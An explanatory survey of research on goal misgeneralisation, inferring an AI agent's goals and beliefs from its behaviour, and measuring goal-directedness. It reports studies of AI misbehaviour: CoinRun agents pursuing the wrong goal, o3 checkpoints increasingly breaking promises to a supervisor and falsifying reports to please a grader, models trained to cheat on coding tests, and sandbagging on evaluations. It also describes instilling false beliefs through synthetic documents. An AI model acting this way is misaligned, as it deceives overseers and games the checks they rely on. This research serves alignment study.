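Now suppose the mouse is simulated and can see both objects. Engineers train it with a reward for cheese, and during training the lamp is always beside the cheese. Heading for the cheese and heading for the lamp are policies that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, so the reward cannot favour either.

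The engineers could retrain the agent with the lamp always on the opposite side from the cheese. Heading for the lamp would then succeed only 25 per cent of the time, so training would favour heading for the cheese. This pre-policy intervention shows what the training process selects for. But the engineers wrote the reward, so they could have predicted the result, and retraining replaces the policy they wanted to understand. An observer learns more from retraining an animal, because nobody wrote down its reward.

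Alternatively, the engineers could freeze the policy and then separate the objects. This post-policy intervention works only because the mouse can see the objects. It shows which one the trained policy tracks, and that may be the lamp even though the reward was for cheese.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A policy that acts incompetently in the new environment has instead failed to generalise its capabilities.

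### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then froze the policies and put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

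This experiment comes close to meeting the three conditions. After the coin moves, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" lead to different routes. The agent avoids obstacles skilfully, which shows that it is competent. It also receives an image that contains the coin, though it might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place.

The agent could also have learned to seek the wall rather than to go right, since the coin had always stood next to a wall. To test this, the researchers made a wall that the agent could walk through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it kept going right. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the same reward.

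An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at staying alive rather than a weak preference for coins, and the agent ran straight past coins.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although it needed only half.

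Varied training helped, but the amount of variation needed differed between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, agents kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region.

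### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, and the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at this policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which policies the learning algorithm tends to find, which may be why 2 per cent made such a difference in CoinRun.

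The paper's remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese then keeps meeting mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the best worst-case result is also within ε of optimal in any mix of the available mazes. In experiments, current versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The method also requires a simulator that can generate the revealing mazes and a reward that is correct in them.

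*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. We do not yet know which of the possible goals an agent will acquire. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes that a theory for predicting this from the training process would be an important advance.

Brown and Young have begun to predict maze agents' preferences from how the agents were trained. Their method, latent policy gradients, assumes that a few hidden variables determine an agent's preferences, and simulates how training would change these variables to increase reward. It predicted the agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. When two successive goal objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent came to value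 that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object, so reversing the two stages could change its final preferences significantly.

So far these regularities seem to be specific to particular experiments. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour over shape, choosing the yellow gem over the red line, even though both teams trained convolutional networks on images of mazes.

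Evidence from controlled experiments on larger systems is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation as one way AI models can become misaligned, and its example is still the coin experiment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. In particular, repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than a different goal.

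GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, was asked to reach a goal square in a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. This behaviour would make sense if the model had acquired a preference for keys, but also if its only goal was to reach the square and it wrongly predicted that it would need the key.

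## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

An agent's choices depend on both what it wants and what it expects its actions to do, so a mistaken belief can look like a different goal. Levine describes a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who assumed the map was correct might conclude that the drone wanted to cause an accident.

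Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define a belief as a probabilistic statement that follows from an agent's internal model of the world. The internal model is a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour, and they make no claim about how the agent works inside.

### One choice with two explanations

Suppose an observer sees a mouse go right on the icy floor. The mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.75 and knows this. The table gives two explanations for its choice.

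| | Value of finding the cheese | Believed chance that the cheese is on the right | Expected utility of right | Expected utility of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-lover | +1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese-hater | −1 | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.70 |

Both mice go right, and both prefer it by 0.40. If mice make mistakes less often when more is at stake, these two will make them equally often. In general, the advantage of going right is u(2p − 1)(2q − 1), where u is the value of the cheese and p and q are what the mouse believes about the ice and the cheese. Changing the sign of u and replacing q with 1 − q leaves this advantage unchanged.

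Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror images included a mouse that hated cheese and chose badly. Here both mice choose well given their beliefs, so assuming the agent is rational doesn't rule out either explanation.

Experience can distinguish the cheese-lover from the cheese-hater. If the cheese is usually on the right, the cheese-hater keeps running into it and starts going left if it can learn. An experimenter can also put the cheese on the left in plain view. The cheese-lover then goes left and the cheese-hater goes right. This test works because the experimenter knows where the mouse believes the cheese is.

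*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates the environment, the goal and the policy. Planning derives the policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the environment, and the paper's own result recovers the environment from the policy and the goal. An observer who knows only the policy is missing both the environment and the goal.

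### What coping with change reveals

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Someone who knows the agent's utility function can extract this model from its policy.

The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a constant, or swapping its values if it is binary. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one of several local interventions occurs at random. It knows in advance which intervention or mixture to expect. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

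A mouse on a dry floor illustrates the extraction. The mouse always reaches the side it picks, and gets a utility of 1 if the cheese is there. A cook puts the cheese on the right with probability 0.8 when a window on the left is open and 0.6 when it is closed. The mouse can't see the window or the cheese, and the experimenter doesn't know these probabilities.

1. The experimenter tells the mouse that, with probability t, she will open the window and let the cook put out the cheese. Otherwise she will put the cheese on the left herself. Going right then succeeds with probability 0.8t, and going left with probability 1 − 0.8t.
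2. She raises t from zero and finds that the mouse switches from left to right at t = 0.625. At that point both sides are equally good, so the unknown probability must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.
3. She repeats the experiment with the window closed. The mouse switches at t = 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.6. The two answers differ, so the window influences where the cheese goes.
4. She repeats it without touching the window. The mouse switches at t = 0.714, which gives 0.7. This is halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, so the window must be open half the time.

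The mouse never sees the window and cares only about cheese, yet the experimenter has learned from it how often the window is open. Richens and Everitt's proof similarly works backwards from the utility along each causal path.

The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. A mouse with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between t = 0.59 and t = 0.66 in step 2, so the estimate could range from 0.76 to 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Weak influences can go undetected. If the window changed the probability only from 0.80 to 0.78, this mouse's choices might not reveal the window's influence.

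The theorem covers "almost all" environments, excluding finely balanced cases such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. A more important restriction is that the decision must not affect the utility through anything else in the environment. The dry floor meets this condition because the mouse's choice doesn't move the cheese, but the icy floor doesn't because the choice affects the mouse's position. Ordinary Markov decision processes don't meet it either. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since they used the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

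### What handling many goals reveals

Richens and colleagues prove a related result for environments in which actions do change the state. The environment now stays the same, but the agent receives a goal as an input and must handle many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

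The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. It must observe the whole state, and the environment must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions and a way to get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. One can then extract from the policy an estimate P̂ that satisfies

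|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose that δ = 0.1 and that a mouse can return to the middle of the icy floor and try again. When it aims right, it lands on the right with probability 0.75. The estimate is within 0.20 of this value if the mouse can handle goals of depth 11, and within 0.065 if it can handle goals of depth 101. The bound is looser in relative terms for rare outcomes, so a capable agent may know little about rare transitions.

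The extraction uses either-or goals. In effect, the experimenter asks the mouse to aim right 100 times and lets it choose whether success means landing on the right at most r times or more than r times. The best choice is "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. A perfect mouse switches at the median number of landings on the right, which is 75, so the experimenter infers that the probability of landing there is about 0.75.

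The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy gives no bounds on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The extraction was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model was still accurate on average. Its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

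The agents in the two theorems need different knowledge. The mouse on the dry floor can cope with somebody opening the window only if it knows that the window influences the cheese and not the other way round. An agent that pursues many goals in an unchanged environment may need to know only how often the two occur together. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

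Neither theorem solves the problem of the cheese-lover and the cheese-hater, because both assume the goal is known. In the 2024 theorem the goal is a utility function, and in the 2025 theorem it is an instruction that the agent carries out well. Neither theorem applies to an agent that privately pursues something else.

The theorems also show only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The recovered model is accurate because an agent with badly mistaken beliefs would not perform well enough to satisfy the assumptions. Richens and colleagues point out that one can instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers what the agent believes, right or wrong. It could expose the error in the drone's map, provided the observer knew where the drone was trying to go.

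### Predicting an agent from one environment

Observers often have records from a single environment and want to know what an agent will do in another. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can predict from such records. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its internal model, and that the observer can see this utility.

They also assume that the agent is **grounded**. This means that, for every decision d, its internal model gives the same probabilities for the observed variables as the real environment does:

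P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

Here V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their real distribution when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for their distribution in the agent's model. Grounding is plausible for an agent that has tried every decision often enough to learn its effects. Grounding rules out the cheese-hating agent above because its belief about the cheese is wrong.

A grounded agent's behaviour after a change can still be uncertain, because different causal models can agree on everything observed so far and disagree about the change's effects. Bellot and colleagues call an agent **weakly predictable** if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every internal model that fits the records, some other decision is better. It is **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

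Suppose the change fixes a variable Z at the value z, that utility Y lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent sees nothing before it decides. The first theorem then states that the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − (P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0

The subscripts show which decision the agent takes. The formula compares the worst case for d with the best case for d*. The records show outcomes only for cases where Z naturally takes the value z. For the other cases, the observer must allow for a model in which d always yields 0 and d* always yields 1. The full theorem has extra terms for what the agent sees before deciding.

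In a medical example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Utility is 1 if the patient's outcome is good and 0 if it is bad. Z is the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can tell them apart.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure Z | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad | good |
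| 2 | 0 | bad | good |
| 3 | 0 | good | bad |
| 4 | 1 | good | good |
| 5 | 0 | bad | bad |

Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system prescribes treatment 1. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, Z, at 1. The records include outcomes at that level for types 1 and 4, but not for types 2, 3 and 5.

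In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all three of these types and treatment 0 works for all of them, so treatment 1 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. The advantage of treatment 1 is then −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it works for 20 per cent and treatment 1 works for everyone, so the advantage of treatment 0 is −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment from the system's past behaviour, even though the system may have a definite preference.

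The observer could rule out treatment 0 if enough of the records were relevant. Suppose a larger share of patients had Z = 1 naturally, still divided equally between types 1 and 4. Once that share passed two-thirds, treatment 1 would be better even in its worst case.

The table shows how the worst cases change under other assumptions that Bellot and colleagues consider. The first three rows are about fixing Z at 1.

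| What the observer can assume | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities are off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that counts at least 90 per cent of good outcomes as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The share of patients with Z = 1 rises from 40 to 90 per cent, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
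| The agent knows that something about Z has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

The second row is an estimate from sampling possible models. The third and fourth rows give lower bounds on the advantage, and the true worst cases may be less extreme. In the last row, an observer learns nothing from past behaviour, since −1 is the lowest possible value. The same is true if the agent's real goal may be unrelated to the utility that the observer measures. Records from several environments narrow the range, and so can knowledge of which variables share hidden causes.

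Even when the environment doesn't change, behaviour doesn't reveal all of an agent's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour can never establish whether an agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour does put some limits on what the agent could believe about the harm it causes.

These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because the theorem uses the agent's responses to a very large set of changes. A few well-chosen experiments may therefore reveal more than a long record from one environment.

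### Changing a belief to expose a goal

An experimenter who can change an agent's beliefs can test what it wants by observing how its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives the details. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows its developers' wishes.

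Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt was unreliable. Some models recognised the test, and one reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as if a false claim were true. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model could have imitated that behaviour.

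Changing one belief was not enough. If a model learns that the grader rewards a coding style and then adopts that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers a feature f and the other authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

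(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers f)

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations and three neutral style features, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

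Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

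To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader instead, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was higher in the cheating versions than in the originals, rising from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

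A small gap could mean that the model doesn't care what the grader wants, or that it didn't recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some environments. The rise during o3's training could also mean that later checkpoints recalled the documents better. The small gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap between them however well it recalled the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined better recall and other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. Their evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

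### Is an instilled belief an intervention on the environment?

Engineers could instead have changed the grader and retrained the model. This pre-policy intervention on the environment would be a poor test of reward-seeking, because training would directly reinforce broken promises even in a model with no belief about what the grader rewards. The documents change the model's belief without rewarding the behaviour, so they isolate the belief's effect on behaviour.

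Instilling a belief by fine-tuning is also not a post-policy intervention, because it changes the model's parameters. It alters part of the policy, and the experimenter has to hope that the rest stays the same. There is some evidence that the rest changed here, since at the early checkpoint both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two fine-tuned copies removes the side effects they share, but not those that differ. The researchers did not broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks.

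Learning a fact also differs from learning that someone intervened to make it true. Developers normally choose graders to reward what they want, so a model that reads about a grader's preferences can reasonably infer what the developers want. It could not infer this if it learned that someone had set the grader's preferences independently of what the developers want. Specifying the developers' preferences as well blocks the inference, which makes the pair of beliefs more like an intervention than either belief alone.

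If fine-tuning changes only the intended beliefs, and the model acts on them, the experiment shows how the existing policy would respond if told that the grader had changed. Richens and Everitt's agents are similarly told about a change. The experiment does not show what policy would result from training with the changed grader.

It also does not show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. One way to tell them apart, based on Kenton and colleagues' first cutting test, is to also instil the belief that nobody will use the grader's scores to change the model or decide what happens to it. A model that wanted approval only for its effects would then have no reason to follow the grader, while one that valued approval for its own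 sake would continue to follow it.

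## Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

The adaptation test gives only a yes-or-no answer, which is too coarse for a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The mouse is not moving at random, but the test's guarantee requires an agent that always chooses the best action. Levine places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on a rising scale of agency, and asks what increases along it.

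MacDermott and colleagues proposed a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It scores how much better one can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a given utility than by assuming it acts at random. Like the compression account of agency, MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

### From a utility to a prediction

A utility function by itself predicts only what a perfect agent would do. To cover imperfect agents, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches each achievable level of expected utility. This choice assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. The resulting predictions range from maximising expected utility, through random behaviour, to minimising expected utility.

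For a single decision *d* made after observing *s*, the predictions have the Boltzmann form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / (sum of the same expression over all available actions)

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, a large positive β puts nearly all the probability on the best action, and a large negative β puts it on the worst. The score uses whichever β predicts the actual policy π best:

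MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum is over all the agent's decisions D. Pa_D is what the agent observes before making decision D, and n_D is the number of actions available at D. The expectation E_π averages over the situations and actions that the actual policy produces. This formula applies to single decisions and Markov decision processes. In other influence diagrams, the maximum is taken directly over the most random policies.

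*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Unlike the mouse on the icy floor, this mouse sees the cheese and never slips, and its cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Because it never slips, 0.8 is the probability that it chooses the side with the cheese. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The best prediction also assigns probability 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. This requires e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. The table includes other mice.

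| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | ln 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −ln 2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | minus infinity | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the 0.8 mouse goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, the best prediction makes this record about 6.9 times as probable as random movement does. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese all ten times, the ratio is 1,024. Larger decision problems can provide more evidence, so they allow higher scores.

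### Computing the score

In a Markov decision process, an action's value depends on what the agent will do later. The algorithm therefore uses a "soft" action value, which assumes that the agent will choose just as imperfectly at later steps:

Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) × log Σ_d′ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′ | S_{t+1})) ]

At the last step, Q is simply the expected utility. The algorithm then works as follows.

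1. Start with some value of β.
2. Calculate the soft action values, working backwards from the last step.
3. Predict each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ).
4. Compare the expected utility of the actual policy with that of the predicted one. Raise β if the actual policy does better and lower it if it does worse.
5. Repeat until the two match, then calculate the score.

The difference in step 4 is the slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β. Accuracy has a single peak, so following the slope upward finds the best β. The 0.8 mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0 for random movement. Setting β = ln 2 also gives 0.6. For an optimal policy, β keeps growing, but the score still converges.

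If the utility function is unknown, the observer can search for it too. The observer picks some target variables, such as the state of the environment, and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. In practice, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters along with β. This search may miss the maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the score. A high score also doesn't show that the utility function it finds is the agent's goal, since many utility functions can explain the same behaviour.

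### Goals that look terminal

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties.

**Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, does not change the score.** An existing method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, lacks this property when a utility is plugged directly into it. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the method gives an average log-probability of −0.13, which improves to −0.018 if the utility is doubled. MEG avoids this because the best β halves when the utility doubles.

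The score ranges from zero, which a random policy gets, to the sum of log n_D over the decisions. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. If two of four moves are equally good, even an agent that always makes one of them scores only ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because you can't predict from the goal which of the two it will choose.

**The score is zero if the agent cannot influence the utility.** Every policy then has the same expected utility, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict the agent's choices.

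A further theorem concerns instrumental goals. Suppose that variables S screen off the agent's decisions D from a target T, meaning that S blocks every path between them in the graph. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

so the agent looks at least as directed at S as at T. The proof gives each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. This new utility ranks all policies exactly as the old one did, so it makes the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues call S a pseudo-terminal goal.

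On the icy floor, where the mouse can't see the cheese, the mouse's position screens off its choice from the cheese. If the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts the same behaviour as the hypothesis that it values the right square at 0.9 and the left at 0.1. The score therefore cannot show that the mouse values its position only as a means of getting the cheese, but the first of Kenton and colleagues' cutting tests can.

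The theorem doesn't apply to position alone if the mouse sees the cheese, because the cheese's location influences both the mouse's choice and its success. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for cheese but 0 for position, because it ends up on each side half the time, so assuming it prefers one side doesn't help predict its moves.

The theorem implies that if tomorrow's state screens off today's decisions from next week's outcomes, an agent directed at those outcomes must also look directed at tomorrow's state. This is useful for monitoring because an observer can find evidence of long-term goals before the long-term outcomes occur.

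### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal square is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square above where its action would have taken it. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere.

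In one experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and otherwise followed its policy. Its score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and 0.008 at ε = 0.9. The unknown-utility score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.09 at the same values of ε, because no utility over states predicted the moves well as they became more random.

The other experiment used optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four.

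| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score with the utility unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. However, the score rises slightly from three squares to four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent consistently heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does.

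When the goal was a single square, the search for an unknown utility produced a lower score than the actual reward did. A perfect search over utilities that included the actual reward would score at least as high, so the search probably failed to find the highest-scoring utility.

Comparing the experiments also suggests that MEG is very sensitive to the kind of mistake an agent makes. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, but making 10 per cent of its moves random reduced the score to 2.4. The soft-optimal model gives serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones, whereas these random moves were just as likely beside the cliff as elsewhere. A low score can therefore mean that an agent pursues the goal but makes mistakes that the model treats as unlikely.

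### What can mislead the score

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent avoidance is no more likely to happen by accident than consistent success. They also offer a signed version, in which the score is negative if the policy does worse than random.

The choice of variables matters more. Suppose the 0.8 mouse always follows its sense of smell, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 in a model where it observes the cheese's location, but 0.69 in a model where it observes the smell, because it then always makes the best available choice.

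Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. An agent can also score low because the chosen variables leave out the one it cares about. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as evidence from a particular set of variables, so a low score does not show that the agent has no goal.

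The score also depends on which situations arise, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a mouse always turns right, and the cheese is visible. The mouse scores 0 for goal-directedness towards cheese if the cheese is on each side half the time, 0.37 if it is on the right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.69 if it is always on the right.

The adaptation test, which changes the environment, handles this mouse better. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might close the gap, but they leave this to future work. On the icy floor, this calculation would need the signed version of MEG. Unsigned MEG is 0.69 for both the cheese-seeker and the mouse with a fixed habit before the cheese moves, and 0.69 for both again once they have had time to adapt, because always making the worst choice scores as high as always making the best.

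MEG has the practical advantages of measuring the degree to which a policy is goal-directed and coming with an algorithm to compute it. But the algorithm requires running other policies in the environment, and may take too much computation for large problems.

### Effort and ability in language models

MEG doesn't separate an agent that makes little effort from one that tries hard with little ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

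GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return possible with the model's abilities − random return)

A score of 1 means the policy makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The mouse that always follows an unreliable nose scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If its nose were perfect and it still reached the cheese only 80 per cent of the time, it would score 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

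The difficulty is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that can be split into parts, and tested the model on each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It may measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.

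The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose there are four blocks, and the combined height of two blocks averages 15 centimetres if they are chosen at random and 17 if they are the two tallest. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 and the model itself 16.2, the model would score (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

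Three other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take any more.

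The goal-directedness score differed from plain performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something general about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Longer contexts did not fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one long conversation.

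The method assumes that models use their full ability on the small tasks. A model that didn't would seem less able than it is, and its score on the large task would be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may take fewer measurements because it is pursuing brevity, not because it lacks goals.

An online reply titled *GDM paper* objected that scores on the benchmark were already close to the maximum, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70. The benchmark therefore leaves little room to detect whether later models are more goal-directed. The reply also pointed out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts. It described detecting models that deliberately underperform in evaluations as a more promising use of the measure.

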